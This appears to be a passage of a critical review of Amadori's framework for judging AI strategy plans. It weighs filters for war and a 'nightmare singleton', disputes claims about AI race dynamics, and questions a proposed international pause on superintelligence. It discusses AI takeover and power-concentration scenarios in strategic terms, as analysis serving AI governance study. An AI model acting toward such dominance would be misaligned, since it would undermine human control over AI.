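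Even with perfect alignment, a plan could still fail by leading to war or a nightmare singleton. If it had a 60% chance of avoiding war and, after that, a 50% chance of avoiding a nightmare singleton, its chance of passing all three filters would be 30%. These figures are only an illustration, since Amadori gives no probabilities.

The filters cover dangers that the six questions can leave out. For example, a method might spread through sales, work for careless users and allow inspections, but a rival state could still start a war because it feared the seller's government. The questions are more useful for improving a particular method, because they separate problems, such as copying and checking, that the filters combine.

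Amadori is too confident about some predictions. Leaders facing defeat in an AI race might prefer foreign dominance to nuclear war, and a government takeover would not always leave a company's staff without influence. Amadori also argues that no balance between AI powers would last, because one would eventually get far enough ahead to win, but this assumes that attack keeps its advantage over defence.

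Amadori thinks only international coordination to slow or stop work on superintelligence, combined with wide public understanding of the danger, can pass all three filters. The same filters apply to this plan. Governments would have to back it with monitoring and deterrence, and a threatened strike on a suspected violator could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. An agency strong enough to stop every secret project might also be hard to restrain.
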